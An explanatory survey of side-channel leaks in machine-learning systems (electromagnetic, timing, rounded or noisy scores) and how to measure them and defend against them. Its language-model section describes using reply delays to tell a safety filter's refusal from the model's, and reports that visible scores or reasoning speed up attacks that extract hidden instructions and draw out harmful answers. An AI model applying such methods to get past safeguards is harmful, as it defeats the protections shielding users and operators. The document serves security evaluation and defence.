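pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The board runs an open-source package called NNOM, which uses a simplified version of softmax that first finds the largest raw score. It loads the scores into the processor one at a time and compares each with the largest so far. The signal during each load depends slightly on the score being loaded. Since most classifiers end with softmax, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the network.

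The attack has two phases. In the first, the attacker uses a copy of the device, where the scores are known, to learn what the signal looks like for each of the 256 possible score values. Coqueret and Sentieys used 1.9 million recordings for this. A trained classifier rarely produces high scores, so they changed NNOM's source code on the copy to make all values equally common.

In the second phase, the attacker sends a picture to the target several times and records the signal each time. The attacker then calculates how well each possible value of a score fits each recording, combines the results and picks the value with the best overall fit. A simple statistical model picked the correct value about 66 per cent of the time after 11 recordings, averaged over the ten scores, but it never recovered one particular score. A neural network trained on the same recordings recovered all ten scores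 within five recordings.

The attacker can then use the recovered scores in an ordinary score-based search. Coqueret and Sentieys compared this with making adversarial examples on a surrogate with the target's architecture. They trained the surrogate on a tenth of the training images, with labels from the target.

| | Scores from emissions | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples that fooled the target | 100% | 56.61% |
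| Average L2 distance | 7.54 | 5.80 |
| Queries | 1.9 million | 6,000 |

The 100 per cent is true by definition, because the search runs on the target itself and counts an example as complete only when it fools the target. Coqueret and Sentieys mention that the search sometimes failed to find an example within its limit of 10,000 steps, but the 100 per cent excludes those failures. The perturbations were also larger than those made on the surrogate. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 7.54 is about 0.27 per pixel for a digit, which is plainly visible. Coqueret and Sentieys attribute the large distances of both methods to the model's coarse, 8-bit input values.

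The number of queries, on the other hand, makes the attack look less practical than it is. The attacker makes the 1.9 million recordings on their own copy and can reuse what they learn against any model that runs on the same board with NNOM. For the target, Coqueret and Sentieys calculate at most 50,000 recordings per adversarial example, or five for each of 10,000 steps. This seems to assume one query per step, although the gradient estimate they describe needs at least two.

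They left a comparison with label-based attacks for future work. If the device shows its decisions, an attacker could run HopSkipJump without a probe, and a few thousand labels might be enough for a digit classifier. The probe is much more useful against a device that shows nothing, such as a sensor that only records what it has recognised. The attacker can then also get the label from the largest recovered score.

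The test conditions favoured the attacker. Coqueret and Sentieys added a signal to the software to mark the start of softmax for the oscilloscope, although they expect that an attacker could find that moment without it. They compiled the software without optimisation, and the board had no protection against this kind of attack. An attacker also needs the same type of board as the target and has to know which software the target uses. As examples of people who could get close enough to the target, they give members of a chip's design team and employees of a hosting company. Someone with that much access may have simpler ways to interfere with a classifier.

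### Networks that stop early

Some networks save time by doing less work for easy pictures. An early-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, partway through. If an exit's confidence is high enough, the network returns that exit's answer and skips the remaining layers. Other designs process a smaller version of the picture first, or skip some layers. Akinsanya and Brennan, in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, measured what the response times of such networks reveal about other people's pictures.

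One example is a web service that tells doctors whether a skin mole looks benign or malignant. The connection is encrypted, but an attacker on the doctor's local network can see when a request leaves and when the reply arrives. The attacker first sends labelled pictures to the service and trains a small neural network to guess the label from the response time. The attacker can then guess the label of the doctor's picture from a single response time.

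Akinsanya and Brennan also divided the response times into groups, because a very fast reply can reveal more than an average one. The table shows some of their results on a local network, including the group with the most accurate guesses.

| Network and pictures | Chance | Accuracy, all pictures | Accuracy, best group | Share of pictures in best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an ordinary network: moles | 50% | 46.8% | – | – |
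| Branchy-AlexNet, with early exits: moles | 50% | 70.4% | 82.6% | 27.3% |
| RANet, tries small pictures first: moles | 50% | 72.3% | 95.1% | 23.4% |
| SDNet, with early exits: faces, three age groups | 33.3% | 43.2% | 94.3% | 5.4% |
| BlockDrop, skips layers: ten kinds of object | 10% | 25.9% | 98.9% | 4.8% |

On images of moles, early-exit networks and networks that start with small images recognised benign moles more quickly, so a fast reply usually indicated a benign mole. The ordinary network's timings were useless to the attacker.

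The leak was also visible over the internet. Akinsanya and Brennan put the service on a Google server in South Carolina and timed it from New Jersey, about 700 miles away. The typical round trip took 13 milliseconds and varied by about one millisecond. With RANet, the best group contained 23.5 per cent of the pictures, and the guesses for it were 86.5 per cent accurate. The attacker in this test was still on the same local network as the victim.

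Accuracy against a real victim may be lower. Akinsanya and Brennan averaged the timings of each test picture over five repetitions on the local network and ten over the internet, but a doctor would normally send a picture once. They also assumed that the server handles requests one at a time, whereas a busy service may process several together. Some of their most accurate groups are also very small. In one test, the guesses were 100 per cent accurate for a group that contained only four of the 10,000 pictures.

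Akinsanya and Brennan didn't test whether these timings help an attacker search for adversarial examples. An attacker who sends their own picture already knows what it shows, so the leak in the mole service doesn't directly help them. But the exit a picture takes is also a rough measure of the network's confidence. With three exits, the response time can place a picture at one of three confidence levels, even while its label stays the same.

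A label-based attack could in principle use the line between two exits as a second boundary. An attacker who finds a picture that only just leaves by the first exit could send slightly altered copies and average the alterations as HopSkipJump does, weighting each by +1 if the copy takes the later exit and −1 if it doesn't. This should give a direction in which the first exit becomes less confident, even while the picture is still far from the real decision boundary. That direction may not be the shortest way to a wrong answer, because the later layers can classify the picture differently. Biton and colleagues name early-exit networks as a subject for future research.

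The timings may also help an operator detect adversarial pictures. Akinsanya and Brennan expected these pictures to pass through more layers in BlockDrop and so take longer. Using the timings, they could tell adversarial pictures from ordinary ones 62.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is too low to identify individual pictures reliably, but timing might contribute to a wider check.

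### Training data and the choice of model

Response times can also reveal whether a developer used a particular collection of photographs for training. Biton and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on 2,000 photographs of people, then timed it on those and on 2,000 others from the same source. A detector tends to be more confident about photographs it was trained on, so NMS should take longer on them. It took 75 seconds or more for 6.8 per cent of the training photographs and 2.9 per cent of the others.

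The attack works on large sets of pictures, not individual ones. The set must be either entirely in the training data or entirely outside it, and the attacker has to know the usual rates for both cases. At the measured rates, about 450 pictures would be enough to decide correctly between the two at least 95 per cent of the time. The attacker doesn't need to see what the detector finds in the pictures, so the method would work on a service that hides its results completely. Biton and colleagues used the two rates to calculate an upper limit on the attack's errors, rather than carrying out the whole attack repeatedly.

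The time the neural network itself takes to run can also help identify the model. It is the same for all pictures of one size, but a large network takes longer than a small one. Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) used this in *Stealing the Invisible* to identify the public model behind a service. They narrowed down 27 candidates by response time, then sent adversarial pictures, which different models tend to misclassify in different ways. They identified the model with 88.8 per cent accuracy, using fewer than 20 queries.

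Oh and colleagues needed more queries to identify only a model's family, but Shukla and colleagues assumed that the service returns its five most likely classes with their probabilities, and that the attacker has pictures like those in the service's training data. Shukla and colleagues aimed to steal the model, and the results of Oh and colleagues suggest that choosing a better surrogate may not help much with fooling it.

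Response times also depend on the server's speed and load. An attacker who has timed the candidates on a different machine may confuse a small model on a slow server with a large one on a fast server. The adversarial pictures don't have this problem, because a model's answers don't depend on how quickly it computes them.

### Language model services

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a marker that ends the reply. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* explains that the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the reply. The person who sent the prompt can already see that length. Someone else watching the encrypted connection can't read the reply, but Akinsanya and Brennan note that an observer can still see the time, size and direction of each data packet.

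Many services send their replies piece by piece, so packet sizes can reveal word lengths. Suppose a medical assistant always answers either "The mole looks benign" or "The mole looks malignant", and sends each word separately. If the encryption hides the letters but not how many there are, the last packet is three bytes larger when the answer is "malignant". Free text is much harder to reconstruct, but a long sequence of word lengths might still reveal a conversation's topic.

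Such a leak threatens users' privacy but doesn't help an attacker who is looking for a prompt that gets past a filter, because the attacker already sees the replies to their own prompts. Timings that expose hidden steps would be more useful to them. For example, a separate filter may refuse a prompt before the language model has started, and its refusal may arrive sooner than one the model writes. The attacker could then infer from the delay which of the two refused the prompt, and work on that one.

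Some models also reason at length before they answer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* mentions a report that one innocent-looking prompt led to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Even if a service hides the reasoning, the wait before the first word of the answer roughly indicates how long the reasoning was.

These signals are likely to be noisy. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different amounts of reasoning. Users also share the hardware, so the delay depends on what other people are doing. And it isn't clear whether the attacker should aim for longer or shorter delays, since a longer one could mean that the model is closer to complying or that its reasoning includes more grounds for refusal. Searching for a prompt that works requires a signal that changes in a predictable direction with each small edit, whereas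 an eavesdropper trying to learn the subject of a conversation only has to tell a few possibilities apart.

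## How is leakage measured?

A signal can carry a lot of information about a system's hidden state and still be useless to an attacker. Measuring leakage therefore requires two numbers, one for how much information the signal carries and one for how much an attack gains from it. Cryptographers have long used both. *A Unified Framework for the Analysis of Side-Channel Key Recovery Attacks* (Standaert, Malkin and Yung, 2006) combines the two kinds of measure to evaluate encryption devices, and *Towards Security Limits in Side-Channel Attacks* (Standaert, Peeters and colleagues, 2007) uses them to compare two countermeasures on an example cipher.

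For image classifiers, the number of bits leaked can be a poor guide to how much the leak helps an attacker. Learning which of 14 common resize settings a service uses reveals at most log₂ 14, or 3.8, bits, and learning which of five families its network belongs to reveals up to 2.3 bits. Knowing the resize setting cut the size of HopSkipJump's perturbations on large images by more than three-quarters, but knowing the family barely helped surrogate attacks.

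### Correlation and the t-test

The simplest measure of information is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Rank correlation, which Biton and colleagues used for NMS times, measures how consistently two quantities rise together. Both can miss a relationship that changes direction. In Nakai and colleagues' simulation, the probability of the correct label fell whether the number of active units rose or fell. If such a curve is symmetric, the correlation is zero, even though the number of active units would still predict that probability well.

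Hardware evaluators more often use Welch's t-test, which checks whether two groups of measurements have different averages. In the usual procedure, Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), the evaluator runs a device many times with one fixed input and many times with random inputs, and records its power use or electromagnetic emissions. At each point in the recording, the evaluator calculates

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

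where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two groups, s₁² and s₂² their variances, and n the number of recordings in each. If t is above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any point, the evaluator reports a leak. When the averages don't really differ, a single point crosses that threshold about once in 147,000 tests.

*Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, calls the procedure widely used. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) applied it to encryption on a microcontroller, with 1.5 million recordings in each group, and found clear leakage despite the countermeasures. The international standard ISO/IEC 17825, first published in 2016 with a second edition in 2024, builds on TVLA. There doesn't seem to be an equivalent standard for measuring how much a leak helps someone fool a classifier.

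A t-test can miss a leak that changes the spread of the measurements but not their average. In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) tested one neuron of a digit classifier on a small chip, which shuffled the order of the neuron's 784 multiplications to hide them. They varied one of the 784 inputs and made 25,000 recordings for each group. In one setting, the t-test stayed below its threshold throughout, but an Anderson–Darling test, which compares whole distributions, crossed its threshold at three points.

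Three crossings are weak evidence, because the recording had 108,300 points and chance would produce 0.7 crossings on average. But Mikulec and colleagues also used the two strongest peaks from the Anderson–Darling test to attack one of the neuron's weights. With 50,000 recordings, they recovered the weight's exponent, which gives its rough size. The strongest peaks from the t-test worked less well. The leak was therefore probably real, but the attack only had to choose among 14 possible exponents for a single weight, which is much easier than copying or fooling the whole classifier.

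Testing many points also makes false alarms more likely. *Rosita++* (2021), a paper on removing leaks from encryption software, notes that the threshold of 4.5 assumes a single test. With 108,300 independent points, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 52 per cent, though it is lower in practice because neighbouring points tend to be correlated.

Evaluators also raise the risk of a false alarm if they repeat the test as recordings come in and stop when the result looks conclusive. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *The Price of Peeking*, measured this effect by giving real recordings random group labels, so that every alarm was false. Depending on the recordings, repeated testing gave a false alarm in 2.7 to 12.9 per cent of trials, compared with 0.0 to 4.7 per cent for a single test at the end.

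Feretzakis and Papaspyridis adapted a test that lets evaluators check the results as often as they like. The evaluator in effect bets that the measurements can predict the group labels, and can report a leak as soon as the starting money has multiplied by 20. If there is no leak, the bets are fair, and the chance of this ever happening is at most 5 per cent. The test stopped early when the leak was strong, but it needed 1.7 to 2.4 times as many recordings to detect weak leaks as reliably as a comparable test with a fixed sample size. All the real recordings came from one device, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

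### Information beyond the label

A t-test gives a yes or no, but an operator may need to know how much leaks. Information theory answers in bits. Let S be the hidden score and M the signal. The entropy H(S) measures an observer's uncertainty about the score, and H(S | M) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the signal. The difference is the mutual information:

I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M)

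In *Efficient Detection and Quantification of Timing Leaks with Neural Networks*, Tizpaz-Niari, Černý and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to ordinary software. Suppose a program has eight equally likely secrets, and its running time sorts them into groups of four, two and two. An observer starts with three bits of uncertainty. After the observer measures the running time, two bits remain half of the time and one bit the other half, so the program leaks 1.5 bits on average. For real programs, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the running time and used it to work out which secrets produce the same time. They estimated that one application leaked 3.0 bits.

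An attacker who can already see the classifier's label gains only what the signal adds to it. The relevant quantity is the conditional mutual information:

I(S; M | L) = H(S | L) − H(S | L, M)

where L is the label. Suppose the photo site's scores fall equally often into four bands, with limits at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the site rejects everything from 0.5 upwards. The label then supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the band.

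| Signal | Bits about the band | Bits beyond the label |
|---|---|---|
| A log entry that names the band | 2 | 1 |
| A slower reply for every rejected picture | 1 | 0 |
| A slower reply for the two middle bands | 1 | 1 |

The two kinds of delay carry the same amount of information, but only the delay for the middle bands gives the attacker information beyond the label. The attacker can learn from it that a picture is fairly close to the decision boundary.

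Many timing experiments don't make this distinction. In *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022) timed image classifiers built with PyTorch, a software library. They traced a leak to the max-pooling step, whose code did extra work whenever it found a new maximum, so its running time depended on the image. On a ten-class image dataset, they could tell 43 of the 45 pairs of classes apart by running time.

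Their test for telling two classes apart was lenient. They compared the classes' median times in several runs, and counted the pair as distinguishable if the number of runs in which one class was slower differed from half the total by at least two. About a third of pairs would pass by chance with ten runs, and about three-quarters with 100. They also trained a network to guess the class from the timings, and it was right 99.35 per cent of the time, but each guess used 50,000 timings (100 pictures of the same class, each timed 500 times).

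As with the mole service, the leak threatens other users' privacy but may not help an attacker who already sees the labels. Shukla and colleagues grouped the timings by class, so their test can't show whether the time also varies with the score within a class. Testing that would require comparing timings for pictures with the same label but different scores.

The measured leakage also depends on the choice of pictures. The log entry reveals an average of two bits across all the site's uploads, but an attacker sends many slightly different versions of one picture. If all of them fall into the same band, the log entry doesn't help the attacker's search. An evaluator should therefore measure the information using the queries that an attack would send.

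When a system leaks information about its design, the hidden state is the design instead of the score. *AIRAVATA* (Duddu and Rao, 2019) measured what an attacker learns about a hidden model as the reduction in uncertainty about its properties, such as the number and type of layers. The probabilities it used were partly subjective, so the results are more useful for comparing attacks than as exact amounts of leakage.

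### What the attack gains

A leak's benefit to an attacker can take two forms:

- **Queries saved** is the difference in queries between an attack without the signal and one with it, at the same success rate and perturbation size.
- **Perturbation reduced** is the difference in perturbation size at the same number of queries and the same success rate.

The other quantities have to stay equal because an attacker can trade one for another. An attack can finish sooner if the attacker accepts a larger perturbation, or look more precise if the evaluator leaves out the images on which it failed.

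If the attacker has to repeat each reading r times and prepares the attack with Q₀ setup queries, the saving per picture is

Q_without − (r × Q_with + Q₀/k)

where k is the number of pictures that share the setup. Suppose a label-based attack takes 5,000 queries. Timing reduces this to 1,500, but the attacker needs three readings of each and 400 setup queries. The attack then costs 4,900 queries for a single picture, a saving of only 100. Over ten pictures, it costs 4,540 queries each, a saving of about 9 per cent. If each query needed four readings, the timing attack would be more expensive than the label-based one.

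Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to link bits directly to queries. They argue that an attacker who accepts a failure rate of ε needs at least

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the number of bits that each reply reveals about whatever the attacker wants to know. The formula can't be a strict minimum. If a reply settled a yes-or-no question with certainty, it would carry one bit and the attacker would need one query, but for a failure rate of one in 1,000 the formula demands about ten. It is more plausible as a rule of thumb for weak, noisy signals, where twice the information should roughly halve the number of queries.

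The experiments are useful even without the formula. They tested three kinds of attack on seven language models: extracting hidden instructions, getting harmful answers, and recovering text that the model had been made to forget. An attacker who saw only the answer needed about 1,000 queries. This fell to about 100 when the attacker also saw the model's scores for each word or part of a word, and to a few dozen when the attacker saw its written reasoning.

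These figures are for attacks that used the replies to choose the next prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin also tried an attack that kept rewording its prompts without using the replies. It needed far more queries, and access to the scores made no difference. An evaluator who tested only that attack would have concluded that revealing the scores was harmless.

### How noise uses up the gain

Suppose two inputs differ by 2 milliseconds in their mean response time, and individual readings vary with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. An attacker times each input n times and compares the averages. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, an observed difference of 2 milliseconds becomes significant when

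n = 2 × (1.96 × 10/2)²

or at about 193 readings of each input. Even then, the attacker would detect the difference only about half of the time, because the observed difference is as likely to be below the true one as above it. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes about 393 readings of each input, and 90 per cent takes about 526.

If the attacker can amplify the difference to 20 milliseconds while the noise stays the same, n falls to about 2. A signal ten times as strong needs only a hundredth of the readings, which is why tiling helped in the attack on the object detector. (Two readings are too few to estimate the noise, so the attacker would have to know it from earlier measurements.)

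Whether a noisy signal is worth using depends on what it replaces. On the spam filter with 100 features, using scores no longer saves queries once each reading needs more than about ten repeats. A signal that needed two repeats would still save most of the queries there, but one that needed 193 would be useless.

An attack that averages over many random directions doesn't need each comparison to be significant. With a difference of 2 milliseconds and the same noise, comparing one reading of each input gives the right order about 56 per cent of the time, and the errors partly cancel over many directions. But if 2 milliseconds is the typical difference between two altered copies of a picture, the attacker still needs roughly 50 times as many directions as with exact readings. A significance test therefore indicates how hard a signal is to read, but finding out how many queries the attack needs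 requires running it.

Network delays can greatly increase the number of measurements needed to detect a timing leak. In *SILENT*, Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) built a web server that took slightly longer to reject a login if the username existed. Detecting the difference took about 1,500 measurements on the same machine, 1,200 over a local network and 7,000 over a longer connection. From another continent, 10,000 measurements were too noisy to estimate the size of the leak. Assuming it was as large as on the local machine, they calculated that detecting it would take 396,562 measurements. An attack that needs few measurements in the laboratory may be impractical for a distant attacker, although someone who can rent a server nearby avoids much of the noise.

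Their open-source tool, also called SILENT, addresses several weaknesses of the t-test for software timing. Response times often have a long tail of slow replies, and one measurement can affect the next, for example by leaving data in the processor's cache. SILENT compares fast, typical and slow replies separately and accounts for dependence between measurements. An earlier tool had reported a leak in an encryption library, but nobody could find the leak in the code. When Dunsche and colleagues reanalysed the measurements with SILENT, the apparent leak disappeared.

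Users can also set SILENT to ignore differences below a chosen size. With enough measurements, an ordinary test will detect differences far too small to exploit. The operator of a classifier could base the limit on the most repeats an attacker would find worthwhile. If that number is ten and the noise is 10 milliseconds, the smallest difference that matters is about 9 milliseconds. This limit would be too high for an attack that averages over many directions.

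SILENT also uses a small first sample to estimate how many measurements a test needs, but the estimate can be too low. For one known leak in encryption software, it estimated that 785 measurements would give a 90 per cent chance of detection. In 1,000 trials with 785 measurements each, it detected the leak only 68.9 per cent of the time.

### Testing a whole system

To measure the gain from one signal in a complete system, an evaluator can run the same attack with the signal switched on and off:

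1. List everything an outsider can observe, including the text, size and timing of replies, headers, error codes, refusals, and any messages that other systems send back.
2. Fix the attack, the pictures, the largest acceptable perturbation and the query budget.
3. Run the attack with one signal available, then again without it. Use the same starting pictures and random choices both times.
4. Count every request, including setup, failed attempts and repeated readings.

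Chip designers use a similar comparison. *SPARC* (2026), a tool that looks for leaks in processor designs before manufacture, simulates pairs of runs with different secret keys but the same message and the same random numbers. Any difference within a pair must then come from the key.

An evaluator can test whether an attack's advantage comes from leakage by replacing its side-channel readings with readings from unrelated queries, which look normal but carry no information about the current picture. If the attack keeps its advantage, the advantage came from something else, such as a better choice of step size. Replacing the readings is safer than removing them, because removal may break an attack that needs them as input.

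Running the same attack without the side-channel signal can give a weak baseline, as in the experiment on NMS times. The evaluator should also run the best available label-based attack and measure the gain over the stronger of the two. Comparing only with random noise, as Nakai and colleagues did, shows that a signal carries some useful information, but not that an attacker would choose to use it.

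Removing signals one at a time can also hide a leak. Suppose the photo site reveals the score both in an email header and in its response time. If the evaluator removes only one of these signals, the attack can use the other, so neither seems to matter, although removing both would slow the attack considerably. It helps to add signals one at a time to the official replies, then remove them one at a time from the complete system.

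The number of pictures limits how small a gain the test can detect. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 pictures with a signal and on 50 of 100 different pictures without it, the difference of ten percentage points has a standard error of about seven, so it could easily be chance. Using the same pictures for both runs usually gives a clearer result, because some pictures are much easier to attack than others.

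### When a test finds nothing

A test that finds no leak doesn't prove that a system is safe. *Rosita++* notes that a passed t-test applies only to the inputs and the number of recordings that the evaluator used. Suppose an evaluator takes 193 timings for each of two inputs, with 10 milliseconds of noise, and observes a difference of 0.5 milliseconds. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to 2.5 milliseconds, so the measurements are compatible with a real difference of 2 milliseconds.

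A confidence interval is more informative than a passing test result because it shows how large a leak the test could have missed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe a recent tool, BLAQ, that uses such intervals. It treats a sufficiently narrow interval around zero as evidence of no relevant leak. It also hides from the measuring software which group each input belongs to. But its intervals cover differences in typical values, so it could still miss a leak that affects only the spread.

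*Rosita* (2019), an earlier paper in the same line of work as *Rosita++*, warns that finding leakage reveals little about whether anyone can exploit it.

Running an attack instead of a statistical test still leaves uncertainty, because the evaluator may have chosen the wrong attack. *How to Fool a Black Box Machine Learning Based Side-Channel Security Evaluation* presents a deliberately misleading example in which one chip ran two copies of an encryption program at once. The unprotected copy used a decoy key and leaked strongly, while the protected copy used the real key and leaked less.

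Two kinds of machine learning model were trained on recordings from one such device and used to attack another. The models learned the decoy's stronger signal and failed to find the real key, so an evaluator who relied on them would have called the device secure. An attacker who knew about the protected copy could find the real key by looking at the signal's variance instead of its average. In simulations, this simpler attack recovered the key easily.

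Few operators would build such a decoy on purpose, but an ordinary defence can mislead an evaluator in the same way. If an operator adds a random delay to every reply, an attack that takes one reading per query may fail while one that averages several still works. Before concluding that the delay has closed the channel, the evaluator has to test attacks adapted to it and count the extra readings as queries.

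## Does hiding or blurring outputs slow attackers down?

Attacks can succeed even when a model's scores are hidden. An early attack on two detectors of malicious PDF files used a search that depended on their scores, and the paper that introduced it suggested hiding them as a defence. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, Huang and Chang, 2017) then attacked the same detectors using only their accept or reject decisions, and got all 500 of its malicious files past both.

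### A search that makes its own score

The attack, called EvadeHC, is meant for someone who wants to email malware inside a PDF file. The attacker can test files on the mail provider's detector by emailing them to their own account. They also have a program that randomly inserts, deletes or replaces parts of a file, and a sandbox (an isolated computer) that opens the file and checks whether the malware still works.

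Enough random changes will break the malware, and enough will also make the detector accept the file. The attacker needs acceptance to come first, so EvadeHC rates each file by

(changes until the malware breaks) − (changes until the detector accepts)

For one file in the experiments, the malware broke after about 42 changes and the detector accepted the file after about 60, a rating of −18. A variant with figures of 42 and 47 would rate −5 and be a better place to continue. A positive rating means that the detector has accepted a file with working malware, and the search is over. Each round works as follows:

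1. Make 20 random sequences of changes, starting from the current files.
2. Use bisection to find where the malware breaks in each sequence and where the detector starts to accept.
3. Stop if acceptance comes first in any sequence. Otherwise, keep the five sequences with the highest ratings.
4. In each of these, go three-quarters of the way to the point where the malware breaks, and start the next round from that file.

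Bisection assumes that a broken file stays broken and an accepted file stays accepted as more changes are made. This is plausible because random changes rarely repair malware. The rating also assumes that some files are closer to acceptance than others. If every change had the same small chance of flipping the decision, regardless of earlier changes, the rating would give no guidance.

Most of the files got past PDFrate, one of the two detectors, in fewer than 500 queries, and the hardest took 786. A random search that didn't use the rating also got every file past both detectors, but it took two to four times as many queries. These detectors were so easy to evade that the attacker hardly needed any feedback.

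Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter by lowering the score at which they reject a file below the usual 0.5 for PDFrate and 0 for Hidost. They allowed about 2,500 queries per file and also ran the older attack, EvadeGP, which sees the scores.

| Detector and threshold | Random search | EvadeHC, decisions only | EvadeGP, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
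| PDFrate, 0.35 | 5% | 35% | 26% |
| Hidost, −0.75 | 8% | 62% | 50% |

EvadeHC did better without scores than EvadeGP did with them. The scores may still have been useful, because the two attacks search in different ways and nobody tested whether EvadeHC would improve with scores. Dang and colleagues think EvadeHC did better because its rating also uses results from the sandbox. The attacker owns the sandbox, so the operator can't hide those results.

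The stricter thresholds protected the detectors much better than hiding the scores did. They may also reduce accuracy very little, since PDFrate's developers had reported almost the same accuracy at thresholds anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. However, the experiment didn't measure how many harmless files the stricter detectors would block.

Dang and colleagues also conclude that their attack defeats two other proposed defences: adding noise to the scores and choosing at random between several models. Their experiments don't support this, because the detectors always returned the same result for the same file. A random result could make a bisection continue in the wrong half.

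### Labels, top answers and rounding

Hiding scores has slowed attacks on image classifiers, as in the tests by Ilyas and colleagues. The HopSkipJump attack has since reduced that benefit, and an attacker can also use a surrogate model to get gradients that the service withholds.

Showing only the top score doesn't help when there are two classes. If the photo site returns "rejected, 0.73", the score for "accepted" must be 0.27.

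Rounding hides small changes in the score, but an attacker can sometimes get around this by making larger changes to the input. Suppose the spam filter with 100 features rounds its linear score to two decimal places. If the attacker raises a feature by 1,000 instead of 1, the score changes by 1,000 times the weight. Rounding adds an error of at most 0.01 to that change, so the attacker learns the weight to within 0.00001, still with one query per feature. In a neural network, a large change moves the input to a region with a different gradient, so rounding is a greater obstacle there.

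Even when a site rounds its scores, the attacker can use the points where the rounded score changes. If a picture's score is almost exactly 0.735, small alterations will make the site return either 0.73 or 0.74. The attacker can treat these as two labels and estimate the gradient as HopSkipJump does, while the picture is still far from the real decision boundary. Coarser rounding leaves fewer of these extra boundaries, and returning only the hard label leaves just the real one.

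Hiding or blurring outputs also takes information away from honest users. A photo site can send borderline pictures to a human reviewer without showing anyone the score, but a doctor who uses software to check a mole needs to see the confidence score.

### Random noise

Some operators can't remove the score because their customers need it, but they can make it less precise. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) added random noise to every picture before the model processed it. A score-based attack compares the scores of a picture and a slightly altered copy. If each has different noise, the difference in score partly reflects the noise.

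The attacker can respond by altering the copy more. In a test on small colour photographs, noise of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 stopped almost no gradient-estimation attacks when the attacker's alterations were equally large. The noise must therefore be larger than the alterations, but more noise causes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. With noise of 0.02, accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.6 per cent on small photographs and from 74.9 to 73.0 per cent on larger ones.

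Attackers can also respond to noisy scores by sending the same picture several times and averaging the results. Suppose each reading is s + e, where s is the score and e is noise with mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is independent across readings, positive and negative errors partly cancel, and the average of r readings has variance σ²/r. Averaging 100 readings therefore reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 and leaves the score unchanged.

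Qin and colleagues tested this with a limit of 10,000 queries per photograph, including repeats. The noise stopped Square Attack on 30.1 per cent of small photographs when the attacker used single readings, and on 12.1 per cent when the attacker averaged ten. On larger photographs, averaging lowered the rate from 35.3 to 17.1 per cent.

Averaging repeated readings didn't help every attack. The gradient-estimation method of Ilyas and colleagues failed on 76.2 per cent of the larger photographs with one reading per input and 78.1 per cent with ten. The method already averages over many random directions, so repeating each reading mainly used up queries it could have used for further steps. With ten times the query limit, it still failed on 69.1 per cent.

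Averaging is also limited when the defender adds the noise to the picture, because the average approaches the model's mean score over many noisy copies, which may differ from the clean picture's score. Qin and colleagues derive an upper bound on the attacker's error that stays above zero however many readings the attacker takes, but the actual error could be lower. The attacker has to fool the model with noise added, so that mean score may be the better guide.

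An operator could prevent simple averaging by calculating the noise from the picture itself, so that identical uploads get identical scores. But if a tiny edit produces completely new noise, the attacker can change one pixel by one step in each copy and average the scores for those copies instead.

### Scores that mislead

Averaging can't remove an error that is the same every time, and two recent defences use such errors to lead the attacker in the wrong direction. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* compares them with three kinds of random noise. The table shows how often Square Attack succeeded within 1,000 queries on small colour photographs. The last column shows how much each defence changed the scores for larger photographs, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2.

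| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Average change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | – | – |
| Noise added to the picture | 80.5% | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Noise added to the raw scores | 64.1% | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Random logit scaling | 47.3% | 0 | 0.33 |
| AAA | 43.4% | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 0 | 0.58 |

Random logit scaling multiplies all of a picture's raw scores by the same random number, from 0.5 to 10. This never changes the top class, but it makes the model look more or less confident from one query to the next. If the service returns precise probabilities for at least three classes, an attacker may be able to cancel the random number. The logarithm of p₁/p₂ is the random number times the difference between the first two raw scores, so

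log(p₁/p₂) / log(p₁/p₃) = (z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

no longer contains it. The ratio reaches zero when the top two classes tie, so it could guide a search. The comparison doesn't include this attack.

AAA makes the reported score rise and fall in waves around the general trend of the true score. When an attack takes small steps, the reported score may improve even as the picture moves away from the boundary. Gradient confusion uses the model's own gradient to choose scores that appear to improve in a misleading direction.

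The misleading direction is partly right. For ten photographs, the average angle between it and the true direction ranged from about 25 to 84 degrees, and many were near 50. A small step at 50 degrees makes about 64 per cent as much progress as one in the best direction, so the angle alone may not explain why so many attacks failed.

The adaptive tests on larger photographs used a different type of network. Averaging ten readings worked against random logit scaling, where 36.2 per cent of attacks succeeded. Against AAA, an attack that reverses direction when it stops making progress succeeded on 40.5 per cent of pictures. Against gradient confusion, the better of the two adaptive attacks succeeded on 30.1 per cent. But one version of the ordinary Square Attack had succeeded on 33.8 per cent in the main tests on the same network, so the adaptive attacks may have been a weak test of that defence.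 Averaging, in particular, cannot help against a defence that always gives the same reply.

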